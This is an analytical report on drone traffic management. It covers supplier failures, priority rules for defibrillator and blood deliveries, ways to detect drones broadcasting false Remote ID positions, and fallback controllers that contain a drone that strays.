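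Unifly's project also ranked availability above the accuracy of data, and both above secrecy. The order is often reversed for office software, but Jessen's experiment shows why availability matters so much here, since a drone that needs an answer within 60 seconds cannot use a correct one that arrives after 61.

### Switching off a supplier on purpose

The directory records what suppliers report about themselves and doesn't check whether they are working, so if one crashes without warning, the directory still lists it as available. ResilienX, a company that sells monitoring software, tested a remedy in central New York in August 2024, with FAA funding. Synborski and Thierry report in *Security & Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems* that the team abruptly shut down a supplier, and the monitoring software detected the failure and changed the supplier's status in the directory to "down".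 Staff then moved the failed supplier's flight plans to a second supplier by hand.

The software passed this test and all the team's other tests, which covered ten types of failure and included 21 real flights. This shows that outside monitoring can work, but ResilienX was testing its own product, and the results don't show how quickly staff could move a hundred plans. A large transfer might also create a surge if the second supplier had to refile all the plans.

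The team proposed a target of under 30 minutes for detecting and responding to critical security incidents and marked it for further study. Amazon's longest delivery flights last about 15 minutes, so even these could take off and land before anyone responded.

In another test, the software received position reports in which a drone seemed to jump from place to place. It recommended closing the airspace around the drone, and the closure took effect once a person approved it. This is a sensible way to protect other traffic from one unreliable drone, but if 20 drones reported impossible positions at once, 20 closures would force many flights to replan just when the planning services were busiest.

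Synborski and Thierry also want a change to the ASTM standard, which provides no way to list all suppliers and their status. A supplier can find another only if the other supplier has recently posted a plan or a closure.

### Letting drones in the air go first

Jessen concludes that the network needs some form of synchronization, priority or both, so that a surge of new plans doesn't hold up a drone in the air. With synchronization, suppliers would take turns. One could reserve an area for a few seconds, finish its check and file the plan while the others wait. An airborne drone would also need priority, because it could otherwise end up waiting behind 40 flights still on the ground.

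Jessen left this remedy for future work and does not estimate how much delay it would cause. For flights still on the ground, the delay would probably be small. If 40 of them waited ten seconds each, the total would be less than seven minutes, which is minor compared with one drone having to abandon its flight.

When many drones stray, the queue for new plans becomes the problem. If ten airborne drones needed new plans in the same area and each reservation lasted five seconds, the last drone would get its plan after 50 seconds, leaving it only ten seconds to act. Checks in separate areas could run in parallel, but that wouldn't help drones that had converged on one district.

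Reservations also create new ways to fail. If a supplier's system crashed after reserving an area, everyone else would have to wait until the reservation expired. A short time limit would reduce that delay but might cut off a supplier with a slow connection. Operators might also declare emergencies to get ahead of the queue, so someone would have to review the claims afterward.

The American shared-airspace network already has a form of priority, but it doesn't solve the problem of sudden replanning. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, describes a revision of the network's rules with two priority levels, high and low, and a compliance deadline of March 6, 2026. A high-priority plan may overlap a low-priority one, even if the low-priority flight is already in the air. An operator must first justify its use of the high level to a committee,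 which might suit a planned medical service but not a parcel drone that a gust has just blown off course.

High priority also doesn't help a plan get accepted first. Its supplier may still have to restart the check, and once the directory accepts the plan, any low-priority flights in its way may also have to replan.

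## What does a disturbance cost medical and utility flights?

A ten-minute airspace closure makes a parcel ten minutes late, which the customer may not notice. If a drone is carrying a defibrillator, the same closure usually means the ambulance arrives first and the flight achieves nothing. A hospital blood sample arrives a little late, and a routine power-line inspection can often wait until the afternoon.

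These flights are also harder to move out of the way. A medical drone often starts without notice and has only one useful destination, such as the garden of a person in cardiac arrest or the landing pad of a particular hospital. An inspection drone has to follow the power line or pipeline because it can't do the inspection from another route. It also flies close enough to damage the line or pipeline. In the Denver simulation, hospital deliveries and inspections made up about a third of all flights.

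### Three minutes ahead of the ambulance

In September 2026, a man in Askim, in western Sweden, had a cardiac arrest at home. The emergency services sent an ambulance and a drone with a defibrillator. Two neighbors noticed the drone, and one fetched the defibrillator while the other started CPR. The man went home after nearly three weeks in hospital, according to Evertiq's *Everdrones drönare räddade liv* (2026), which relies on the drone's operator, Everdrone. Evertiq's *Everdrones sjukvårdsdrönare bidrog till att rädda liv i Borås* (2026) reports that in July another of the company's drones arrived at a cardiac arrest in Borås before the ambulance.

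Single rescues don't show how often a drone makes a difference. Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in cases*, examined 123 deliveries in the same region from 2020 to 2023 where the drone beat the ambulance. Bystanders gave CPR to 62 of the patients and attached the defibrillator to 26, and four received a shock. Many of the others showed signs of life or were clearly dead, and a defibrillator shocks only certain heart rhythms. After dispatchers received training and reminders, the share of patients receiving CPR who had a defibrillator attached rose from 27% to 50%, although press coverage of the project may have contributed.

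An earlier trial in the region, reported in *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival in real-life* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2023), also counted alerts that did not lead to a take-off. Of 211 alerts, 72 led to a take-off and 58 to a delivery. The drone arrived before the ambulance in 37 of the 55 cases where both arrival times were known, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Two patients received a shock before the ambulance arrived, and one of them was alive a month later.

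Air traffic control closures prevented take-off in about 31 (22%) of the 139 alerts where no drone flew. If those drones had flown and done as well as the others, a defibrillator would have arrived before the ambulance about 16 more times. Closed airspace was therefore already keeping some patients from getting an early defibrillator, even without stray drones.

A drone's lead over an ambulance varies widely from place to place. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, 14 of them simulations. In tests in rural Sweden, the drone took about 5 minutes and the ambulance 22. In a Danish city, drones delivered all 16 defibrillators sent to real alerts, but their median flight took 4 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 25 seconds for the ambulance. *Strathclyde Researchers Explore Defibrillator Drones To Improve Cardiac Care* (Downie, 2026)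 reports a model for Greater Glasgow in which drones deliver within six minutes in 86% of cases, a figure that real flights have not yet confirmed.

A drone that arrives before the ambulance may not lead to an earlier shock. In a British simulation with one bystander per patient, *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response for* measured a median of 4 minutes 35 seconds between the drone's arrival and the first shock. That is longer than the typical lead that drones had over ambulances in Sweden, so a bystander who is alone with the patient may not have delivered a shock by the time the ambulance crew arrives.

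### Samples that can also go by road

Hospital samples are less sensitive to delay. A van can take more than half an hour to travel between Guy's Hospital and the laboratory at St Thomas' in London, while a drone takes less than two minutes, according to *NHS blood samples to be delivered by drones in London first* (Guy's and St Thomas', 2024). Healthcare Management's *London's NHS drone delivery network expands* reports that the first phase carried more than 6,000 samples and cost 28% less on average than urgent courier vans. In its airspace trial document, Apian limited the operation to ten round trips a day, flown one at a time and lasting about four minutes each.

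Blood for transfusion can also travel by drone without harm. In a British trial, investigators flew ten units of red cells 68 kilometers, sent another ten by road, and found no loss of quality in the flown units, according to AABB's *Drones Complete UK’s First ‘Beyond Visual Line of Sight’ Blood Delivery* (2024). Cheng and colleagues mention routine blood deliveries in several countries, mostly serving remote areas.

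Paramedics in one Florida county may soon be able to call a drone to bring blood to a patient who is bleeding heavily, according to *Drones Could Soon Fly Blood, Defibrillators And Medicine To Patients* (Vohnoutka, 2026). Such a flight would be much closer in urgency to a defibrillator delivery than to a laboratory run.

### A route that has to follow the line

Inspections are usually less urgent, but a closure is more likely to disrupt them. Suppose an authority closes a circle with a radius of one kilometer at a random spot in a large region. The circle covers a given address if its center falls in the roughly 3 square kilometers within a kilometer of that address. It touches a straight ten-kilometer power line if its center falls in the roughly 23 square kilometers within a kilometer of the line. The closure is therefore about seven times as likely to affect an inspection of the line as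 to cover the address. A parcel drone whose route crosses the circle could fly around it, but the inspection drone would have to skip the closed section and come back later.

Only some aircraft can wait out a disturbance in the air. In *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by the nonprofit research organization CNA, two small quadcopters could fly for 15 and 30 minutes on a battery. Hovering for ten minutes would use two-thirds of the first one's flight time and one-third of the second's. The study's two larger hybrid aircraft could stay up for four or five hours, so the same wait would use little of their flight time.

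CNA ranks routine inspections of bridges, power lines and pipelines above parcels but describes them as not time-sensitive. It ranks damage assessment higher than routine inspections. After a storm, a repair crew may need to know where the line is broken before it can start work, so a delayed flight can prolong the power cut. If 6,000 homes were waiting on that one flight, a ten-minute delay would add a combined 1,000 hours without power.

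### What ten minutes would cost

The estimates below assume that the drone is ready to leave just as the closure begins.

| Flight | Backup | Cost of a ten-minute closure |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator to a home | Ambulance, already on its way | Nearly always the drone's whole lead, typically about three minutes |
| Sample between the two London hospitals | Van, more than half an hour | Ten minutes, but the drone still arrives before a van |
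| Blood for a bleeding patient | Drive the patient to a hospital | Up to ten minutes without blood |
| Routine line inspection | Fly later | Ten minutes of the crew's time, perhaps a second launch |
| Damage assessment after a storm | Crew checks the line from the ground | Up to ten more minutes without power |

If a drone carrying a defibrillator is delayed, the patient loses at most the drone's lead over the ambulance. In the quarter of Swedish cases where the drone gained the most time, its median lead was 7 minutes 52 seconds, so after a ten-minute wait it would have arrived first in very few cases, if any. According to the 2023 trial, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without treatment. Losing the overall median lead, which was shorter, would therefore reduce that chance by about 20% to 30%, assuming a bystander would have used the defibrillator at once.

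Most closures would not affect a patient. The Swedish drones received about two alerts every three days, so the chance of one arriving during a ten-minute closure of their whole area would have been less than 1%. Of the 72 flights that took off, only two led to an early shock. The average harm from a closure is therefore low, but in a rare case someone could die because of it. Longer or more frequent closures would raise the risk roughly in proportion.

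If the drone is already flying, a detour may be enough, unless the patient's home is inside the closed area. At the Swedish drones' typical speed of 48 kilometers an hour, each extra kilometer takes 75 seconds, more than a third of the median lead.

The London laboratory run can tolerate a longer delay. Waiting for the drone is faster than sending a van unless the closure lasts nearly half an hour. However, when a drone has strayed, it may be unclear how long the closure will last. If staff wait 25 minutes before calling a van, the sample takes almost an hour to arrive. For urgent samples, sending the van right away may be safer.

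### Who may go first

Under the ASTM standard, a supplier attaches a priority level to each plan. The aviation authority decides which levels exist, who may use them, and whether two plans at the same level may overlap. A higher-priority plan may displace plans the network has already accepted. The draft American rules, which have two levels and a review committee, would allow it to displace flights already in the air as well.

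In Europe, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664, the main U-space regulation, gives priority to the "special operations" listed in the European rules of the air. These include police missions, search and rescue, firefighting and medical flights, but not a company's inspection of its own power line. Suppliers must update or withdraw existing flight authorizations when new airspace restrictions require it. The regulation is less explicit about what happens to a low-priority drone already in flight when a medical drone needs its airspace.

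When two flights have equal priority, European rules, like the ASTM standard, favor the one that filed first. This works badly for the most urgent flights. The Swedish defibrillator drones took off a median of 80 seconds after dispatch, so they would almost always file last. The European priority list doesn't rank one medical flight above another, so a drone carrying a routine blood sample could keep a defibrillator drone off the route by filing a minute earlier. The suppliers or operators would have to resolve the conflict between themselves.

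Crewed ambulance helicopters also compete for this airspace, but they might not file drone flight plans. Evertiq's *FLARM gör Everdrones drönare synliga för ambulanshelikoptrar* (2026) reports that Everdrone and the helicopter operator Avincis have tested a way for helicopters to detect medical drones electronically. The equipment sends the drone's position to the helicopter's normal flight systems, which helps the crew avoid the drone but doesn't determine which aircraft has to wait.

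### Fair to whom?

Serving whoever files first favors operators who know their flights in advance. In an earlier simulation from CNA's *The Future of Drone Deliveries*, two warehouses in suburban Maryland made 12,000 deliveries over 12 hours. On average, nearly 9% of flights were canceled, but no flight filed 12 or 24 hours ahead was canceled in any of the 1,000 runs. An operator could exploit this by reserving airspace for orders it doesn't have yet.

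CNA's newer study tested giving some flights priority as a remedy. It used four levels, from lowest to highest: parcel deliveries and other routine flights, inspections, urgent public-safety missions, and emergencies. Operators chose the level for their own flights. A higher-priority flight could displace a lower-priority one before take-off but not in the air.

In simulations with 250 flights a day, prioritization reduced cancellations of high-priority flights by 91%. Total cancellations rose by about 15%, and replanned flights fell by about 20%. The benefit went to 18 of the 250 flights, while the other 232, all parcel and food deliveries, were cancelled more often. A displaced parcel flight could in turn displace another that had filed later, and so on.

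The software could delay flights to resolve conflicts but could not change their route or altitude, so real networks should lose fewer flights. The simulation also assumed that operators filed emergency flights 15 minutes before departure, far more notice than they would get for a cardiac arrest.

CNA also tried a lottery, which collected the plans for each hour and scheduled them in random order within each priority level. It reduced cancellations by 84%, and pilots liked getting all their changes at a predictable time. But a flight filed for the current hour had to wait until the next hour, even in an emergency. CNA suggests studying a mixed system in which emergency flights skip the lottery.

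Closures applied to flights at every priority level. In July 2025, CNA tested its software with real drones near Fairbanks, Alaska. In one scenario, a closure postponed a top-priority mission, a mock delivery of a defibrillator to a hiker, by 30 minutes. The closures in these tests came with at least half an hour's notice, but a stray drone would arrive without such notice.

### When too many flights are urgent

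The case for priority is strong when few flights use it. The Swedish trial averaged about three take-offs every two weeks, and a typical flight took a little over three minutes to reach the patient. Giving such flights priority would burden parcel companies very little. The objection is that others will want priority too, and the Alaskan tests provide two small examples.

On the last day, the pilots could schedule their own missions. Higher-priority flights kept displacing the commercial pilot's deliveries, so the frustrated pilot combined several of them into one flight, which went outside the filed blocks. During the tests, someone also changed a flight's priority to "emergency" so that it could leave immediately, because time was short.

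These improvised decisions in a test don't show how often companies would cheat. The pilots also had trouble staying inside their blocks in general, because their planning tablets weren't connected to the flight controls. But a delivery company would have a stronger motive to cheat than the pilots in Alaska, who weren't losing money over late parcels.

False emergency claims harm real emergency flights as well as parcel flights. In CNA's simulation, 8 of the 250 flights were emergencies, or about 3%. If a quarter of the parcel and food flights also claimed to be emergencies, the top priority level would hold 66 flights, or 26%. About a quarter of a real emergency flight's conflicts would then be with another flight at the same level, and it would usually lose those conflicts because it filed last.

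The American committee is a reasonable check on which services may use high priority, but it can't tell whether a particular flight is urgent. Emergency call records could help. In Sweden, the dispatch center's classification of a call triggered the drone alert automatically, so there was a record outside the operator's control. A supplier could require a reference to such a record for each high-priority flight, or an authority could check the flights against the records afterward.

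Auditors would have to judge each flight by what the dispatcher knew at the time, not by the outcome. Ambulance crews treated a cardiac arrest in only 68 of the 211 Swedish alerts. Most of the other patients were already dead or had a different condition, which the dispatcher could not have known for certain. Penalizing operators for these flights would discourage them from sending drones when a patient might need one.

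### When the medical or utility drone is the stray

A medical drone can itself leave its route. If it has high priority under the American draft rules, its flight plan may already overlap those of other drones in the air, so they may have less room to avoid it. Its operator may also hesitate to end the flight because someone is waiting for the delivery.

The payload adds little to the force of a crash, since the Swedish defibrillators weighed about 800 grams on a drone of roughly ten kilograms. But losing the payload can harm a patient far from the crash. A laboratory may need another blood sample, and a bleeding patient may have to wait for a replacement unit of blood.

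A heavier payload can also make a delivery less accurate. Cheng and colleagues cite a test in Thailand in which the largest landing error was about 3 meters without a load, 28 meters with 2 kilograms, and 195 meters with 4 kilograms. At the brisk walking pace assumed in guidelines, about a minute and a half per 100 meters, a bystander would need about three minutes each way to fetch a defibrillator from 195 meters away. The walk there alone would use up nearly all of the drone's typical lead.

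An inspection drone's position matters more than its payload. CNA's aircraft flew in blocks 600 or 1,500 feet wide (about 180 or 460 meters), while an inspection drone may be only a few meters from a power line. Like the first drone that hit the Arizona crane, it could crash without leaving its block. The damage could extend well beyond the drone. When the Amazon drone came down in Michigan in November, the utility had to cut power to a home to remove it from the lines.

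A stray medical drone may particularly endanger ambulance helicopters, since both fly to hospitals and accident sites. The Swedish equipment would help a helicopter crew avoid a drone that is off its route but whose position reading is still correct. If that reading is wrong, the crew would see the drone in the wrong place.

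## How can a deviating drone be detected if its own reports may be false?

The traffic system gets a drone's position mainly from the drone itself. If the drone's reports are false, comparing them with the flight plan won't reveal the deviation, and someone has to measure its position independently. Radio receivers, radar and cameras can do this to some extent, but they take time, miss some false positions, and raise false alarms that could disrupt more flights than the deviating drones would.

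A monitor has to distinguish three situations. In an open deviation, the drone leaves its blocks of airspace and its reports show this. In a hidden deviation, it leaves them while its reports place it inside, perhaps because its receiver is using false satellite signals. In an impersonation, the drone keeps to its plan while someone else broadcasts a false track under its identity.

| Situation | Reported position | Real position | Result of conformance monitoring |
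|---|---|---|---|
| Open deviation | Outside the blocks | Outside the blocks | Correct alarm |
| Hidden deviation | Inside the blocks | Outside the blocks | No alarm |
| Impersonation | Inside, with a second track elsewhere under the same identity | Inside the blocks | No alarm, or an alarm about the wrong drone |

### Why a clean record proves little

Because conformance monitoring uses reported positions, it reliably catches only drones that report their deviations truthfully or stop reporting. A drone that reports truthfully can give further warning through Remote ID. Under the US rule, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the broadcast includes an emergency status that the pilot or the drone can set, for example after a lost radio link. The FAA also suggested that a drone that can't determine its position could broadcast zeros instead.

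The autopilot keeps the false position on the route, so a fleet with hidden deviations could score 100% conformance, above the typical 95% minimum.

When an attacker impersonates a drone, what the monitor detects depends on where it gets its data. If it uses the operator's own data link, it correctly finds that the real drone is conforming but misses the false track, which nearby drones may be trying to avoid. If it uses Remote ID broadcasts, it may raise a false alarm about the real drone.

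Measuring a drone's position from outside the drone solves most of the problem of false reports. A University of Utah study, *Air Mobility Trajectory Anomaly Detection and Operational Advancement* (Sacharny, Henderson and Liu, 2022), proposes checking reported positions against radar or other ground sensors. If the reported position matches the flight plan but the sensor reading matches neither, the drone is probably hiding a deviation, or the sensor is wrong.

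### What a Remote ID message proves

A drone with standard Remote ID broadcasts its serial number or a temporary session number, its position, altitude and velocity, the position of its control station, the time, and its emergency status. It broadcasts at least once a second over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so an ordinary phone can receive the signal. The FAA wanted the public and the police to be able to find a drone's operator, and also expected the position to help other aircraft nearby. Amazon pointed out in its comments on the draft rule that Remote ID was not being used to keep aircraft apart, but researchers now often assume that drones will use it that way.

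American rules don't require any proof that a message came from the drone it names, according to *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025). The industry standard for Remote ID includes an optional digital signature, but a receiver needs an internet connection to check it. The DRIP Working Group, which develops internet standards for drone identification, writes that the initial rules and standards "do not address trust".

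The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) accepted an industry standard only with the added requirement that the equipment prevent anyone from altering or disabling the broadcast. This makes it harder for an operator to falsify messages from a compliant drone. But it can't stop a separate transmitter from using that drone's identity, and it doesn't help if the position was already false when it reached the Remote ID equipment.

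Veara and colleagues simulated how unauthenticated messages could affect other traffic. Four drones started at the corners of a 40-meter square and flew to the opposite corners, using Remote ID to avoid one another. When the researchers added messages from five nonexistent drones, all four drones changed course. None collided, but in a crowded area an unnecessary detour could take a drone into someone else's airspace.

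One remedy for forged messages uses secret keys that the drone releases with a delay. Each message carries a short code calculated with a key that only the drone has. About a second later, the drone publishes that key in its next message, and receivers use it to check the earlier code. A forger can't use the published key because it is no longer valid for new messages. Every key also traces back mathematically to a value that the operator registered with a service supplier before take-off, so a stranger can't simply invent a set of keys.

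With this protection, the four simulated drones ignored ten false neighbors and flew straight to their destinations. The method takes about 10 milliseconds to prepare a message, compared with 1.2 seconds for a conventional signature. However, the operator loads only enough keys for the planned flight, after which the drone goes back to sending unauthenticated messages. A deviating drone that stays in the air longer than planned could therefore lose its protection when other drones most need to know where it is.

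Authentication would deal with most impersonations but not hidden deviations. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026) points out that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. Veara and colleagues explicitly leave false satellite positions out of their design.

### Planning around a doubtful neighbor

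A radio signal weakens with distance, so a receiver can check a drone's reported position against the strength of its signal. In open air, doubling the distance weakens the signal by about 6 decibels. If a drone reports that it is 200 meters away but is really 400 meters away, its signal will arrive about 6 decibels weaker than expected.

Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, turned this into a way of avoiding drones that report false positions. It has four steps:

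1. **Judge the message.** Software predicts how strong the signal should be and compares this with the measurement. It squares the difference and divides it by the normal amount of variation. A large result suggests that the position is false.
2. **Locate the transmitter.** A ground station collects signal strengths from at least four other drones. It needs four because there are four unknowns: three coordinates and the transmitter's power. It then tracks the transmitter by assuming that it is either flying at constant velocity or accelerating steadily.
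3. **Draw a zone to avoid.** The zone is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the estimated position. It is meant to be larger in directions where the estimate is less certain.
4. **Replan.** Every half second, each drone compares its possible next movements. It gains up to 200 points for reaching its destination and loses up to 1,000 for entering the zone, so it normally goes around.

The researchers simulated deliveries over one square kilometer, with 4 to 16 ordinary drones and one that flew straight ahead while reporting a position a fixed distance from its real one. They ran each traffic level 30 times with this method and 30 times with drones that trusted every message. A near miss meant coming within 50 meters. The table shows averages per run.

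| Ordinary drones | Near misses with the false reporter, trusting → checking | All near misses, trusting → checking | Time the false reporter was inside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.30 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.73 → 0.10 | 1.93 → 1.73 | 80% |
| 12 | 1.40 → 0.37 | 4.93 → 4.07 | 89% |
| 16 | 2.20 → 0.23 | 8.97 → 7.00 | 84% |

With 16 ordinary drones, checking the signals prevented almost 90% of near misses with the drone sending false reports. Total near misses fell by only 22%, because most were between ordinary drones, and those did not decrease. With four drones, Webb and colleagues report nine near misses with checking and eight without, which contradicts their statement that the total fell at every traffic level. The difference could easily be chance.

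The problem is more serious with four drones, where the average error in locating the false reporter was about 240 meters, compared with 50 to 60 meters in heavier traffic. The researchers expect poor measurements to enlarge the zone, so that drones keep a greater distance when the estimate is uncertain. But the zone's average radius was smaller with four drones, at 82 meters, than in heavier traffic, at about 88 meters. In the four-drone case, the false reporter was outside the zone more than half the time.

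The simulation also skipped the first step, detecting the false report. The researchers triggered the alarm automatically after five seconds so they could test the later steps under equal conditions. The results therefore show what drones can do once they know which neighbor is reporting a false position, but not how quickly they would find out. The simulation didn't include signals reflecting off buildings either, which would make distances harder to estimate in a city. Some of the same researchers are now preparing tests with real radio equipment, according to *Detecting Falsified UAV Telemetry* (Ward, Isaacson and colleagues, 2026).

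Another weakness of using other drones as receivers is that the ground station learns their positions from their own reports. The check would therefore miss a position error shared by all the drones in a district, because the signal strengths would still match the reported distances. A receiver at a fixed, surveyed position on the ground would not share the error.

### Why a bigger lie can be harder to catch

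Dickerson and colleagues simulated six such ground receivers in a circle with a radius of 600 meters around a protected site, while a drone flew past at 12 meters per second. When the drone reported a position 200 meters from its real one, a test using 20 seconds of messages detected the false report 67% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The test's performance was limited partly because Remote ID messages don't include the drone's transmit power. A weak signal could come from a distant drone or from a nearby one with a weak transmitter, so the test relies on the pattern of signal strengths across all six receivers. With the transmit power unknown, no test of this kind could have detected the false position more than 85% of the time. An older approach, which estimates the drone's position and raises an alarm if it is too far from the reported one, detected only 1% of false positions,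 even with ten times the false-alarm rate. Its estimates were sometimes two kilometers off for drones that reported their true positions, so the alarm threshold had to be very large.

A larger falsification is not always easier to detect. If a drone claims to be very far away, its claimed distance from every receiver is nearly the same. The software can then explain most of the signal pattern by adjusting its estimates of the transmit power and how quickly the signal fades. For very large falsifications in the least favorable direction, the researchers' formulas give a detection rate of only about 26% in 20 seconds.

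A signal's limited range may help reveal a drone that has wandered kilometers from its route while still reporting positions on it. A low-power signal doesn't normally travel that far, and in the simulation, receivers more than a kilometer away began to lose it. Knowing the transmit power would let software use this clue properly, and it increased the evidence ninefold in the worst case. A certified power level for each drone model would probably be more trustworthy than a figure in the message, which could also be false.

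The receivers work best when they are about as far from the protected site as the suspicious drone is. Placing them in a circle with half or twice the ideal radius meant that the test needed 4 to 11 times as many messages. A drone hovering near the center is almost impossible to check, because it is about equally far from every receiver.

### Other ways to measure a drone's position

Locating a drone by its signal's arrival times doesn't require knowing its transmit power. If several receivers record exactly when they receive the same message, software can work out where it came from. But radio waves travel 30 meters in a tenth of a microsecond, so even tiny clock errors matter. Webb and colleagues note that this approach needs a dense network of synchronized ground receivers.

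A single base station can also measure the direction of a signal and the small change in its frequency caused by the drone's movement. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined both with signal strength and a prediction of the drone's next position. In simulations, this detected false messages better than any of the measurements alone. The method required an array of 64 antennas, far more equipment than an ordinary Remote ID receiver has.

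All these methods depend on the drone transmitting something. Radar, cameras and microphones don't, but in a city, buildings block radar and cameras, and traffic noise can drown out propellers. A small drone can also resemble a bird, and the Utah method assumes that its sensors can tell the two apart most of the time. Range is limited too. The sensors on Amazon's MK30 have a one-kilometer range for crewed aircraft, and would presumably detect a much smaller delivery drone only when it was closer.

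These sensors also can't tell who is flying the drone. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) describes a way to find out. If a detected drone sends no identity, the system searches the flight authorizations for an operator who might be flying at that place and time. A mismatch can be innocent, for example if an operator forgot to renew a registration or a supplier was slow to update the database.

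Covering a whole city with drone detection equipment is difficult partly because of the cost. Alkadi and Shoufan (2021), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Traffic Management Solution Using Crowd-sensing and Blockchain*, consider most of this equipment expensive and hard to scale up, so they propose using the public's phones to collect Remote ID messages. Operators would pay a deposit before each flight and lose some of it if data from the phones showed that the drone had broken the rules. This coverage would be cheap, but if a drone broadcasts a false position, the phones receive that same false position. A phone on its own can show only that the transmitter was within radio range.

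### Making abnormal flights stand out

Another approach is to make normal flights more alike. In the Utah design, drones fly along fixed one-way lanes instead of choosing their own routes. A monitor can then look for drones that are outside the lanes or flying in the wrong direction, using only a map of the lanes. With free routes, it would need every operator's flight plans, so the lanes also protect operators' privacy.

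Sacharny and colleagues represented the lanes over part of Salt Lake City as 454,331 points, two meters apart, each with a direction of travel. For each position of a drone, their software finds the nearest point and calculates the distance to it and the cosine of the angle between the drone's direction and the lane's. The cosine is 1 if the drone is flying the right way, 0 if it is crossing at a right angle, and −1 if it is flying against the traffic.

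The researchers used these numbers to train a small neural network on simulated flights, with 100 normal flights and 100 of each of five abnormal types, such as a hobbyist flying in circles or a drone taking a direct route between two places. The network recognized all the normal flights and never mistook an abnormal one for normal. It confused some of the abnormal types with one another, correctly identifying between 83% and 100% of each.

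These simulated flights were relatively easy to classify because the abnormal ones were barely disguised. The reported results also seem to include training flights. The network examined complete flights, so it could correctly label a drone only after it had landed. A monitor could use the distance and direction during a flight, but it would have less information.

A drone that follows the wrong lane, or the right lane at the wrong time, would pass both checks. To catch it, the monitor would also need the schedule. Independent sensors are still needed even with lanes, since a drone can falsely report positions that follow a lane perfectly.

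Delivery drones would also cause false alarms, because they have to leave the lanes to reach people's backyards and may move 30 meters sideways to avoid another drone. The network wrongly flagged none of the 100 normal flights, but it could still produce many false alarms in daily use. If it wrongly flagged 3% of normal flights, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100. With 5,000 flights a day, a 3% error rate would mean 150 false alarms.

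### Five false alarms a day, or 150

The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector runs. Suppose a city has 5,000 flights a day, each lasting ten minutes. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate that checks each flight once would raise about five false alarms a day. But the test by Dickerson and colleagues has a 0.1% rate for every 20 seconds, and a ten-minute flight contains 30 such periods. Running it continuously would produce 150,000 checks and about 150 false alarms a day.

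Now suppose that every alarm closes some airspace for ten minutes, affecting a tenth of the city's routes. About 69 flights take off in any ten minutes, so each closure would delay about seven of them by an average of five minutes, or 35 minutes in total per false alarm. About seven drones already in the air would also need new routes.

For comparison, if one flight in 10,000 had a hidden deviation and the detector caught all of them, it would find one every two days.

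| Each day | One check per flight | A check every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5 | 150 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 11 | 1 in 300 |
| Take-offs delayed | 35 | About 1,040 |
| Total delay | 3 hours | 87 hours |
| Chance that a closure holds up a given medical flight | 0.7% | 19% |

With continuous checks, an average of two closures would be in force at any time. Staff who saw 300 alarms for every real deviation would probably start to ignore them.

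If the errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm to one in a million, or about one a week across the city. But a building that weakens a drone's signal for 20 seconds may well do so for the next 20. Dickerson and colleagues assumed independent errors and left this problem for later work. Confirming the alarm with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would be safer because the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

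Waiting for a second alarm also makes the detector slower and less sensitive. A test that detects a false position 67% of the time would detect it twice in a row only about 45% of the time. By the second alarm, 40 seconds would have passed, and an MK30 at cruising speed would have flown 1.2 kilometers.

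## Which measures on board, in the fleet and in the airspace would contain a deviation?

How much airspace a deviating drone makes unusable for other operators depends mostly on how late they learn of the deviation. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a published result, that a drone flying at 15 meters per second leaves its plan over a district of 25 square kilometers, the size of the simulated area in Denver. If other operators hear nothing for 60 seconds and don't know which way it turned, it could be anywhere within 900 meters, a circle of about 2.5 square kilometers, or a tenth of the district. If the warning reaches them after 10 seconds, the circle covers about 0.07 square kilometers.

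For a speed v and a delay t, the area is

A = π(vt)²

A delay six times as long therefore makes the area 36 times as large. The table also shows the effect of ten drones straying from random places, allowing for overlap between their circles but ignoring the district's edges.

| Delay before others know | Distance the drone may have flown | Area for one stray | Share of the district, one stray | Share of the district, ten strays |
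|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 0.07 km² | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 450 m | 0.6 km² | 2.5% | 23% |
| 60 seconds | 900 m | 2.5 km² | 10% | 66% |
| 2 minutes | 1,800 m | 10 km² | 41% | 99% |

Higher speed enlarges the circles just as a longer delay does. An Amazon MK30 cruises at about 30 meters per second, so each of its circles would be four times as large.

### A simple controller that can take over

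Robust training makes a learned controller less likely to err, but engineers still have to plan for the errors that remain. A common answer is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody can guarantee to be safe, normally flies the drone. A second controller is simple enough to check thoroughly and might only be able to brake and hover. A monitor switches to the second controller when the drone approaches the point where that controller could no longer recover.

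This design addresses errors in the main flight software, whether engineers wrote it or trained it. *GURU* (2026) describes its use in aerospace flight control and spacecraft, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that tests before deployment can't anticipate everything a learned system will encounter. Neither paper estimates how many drone deviations the design would prevent.

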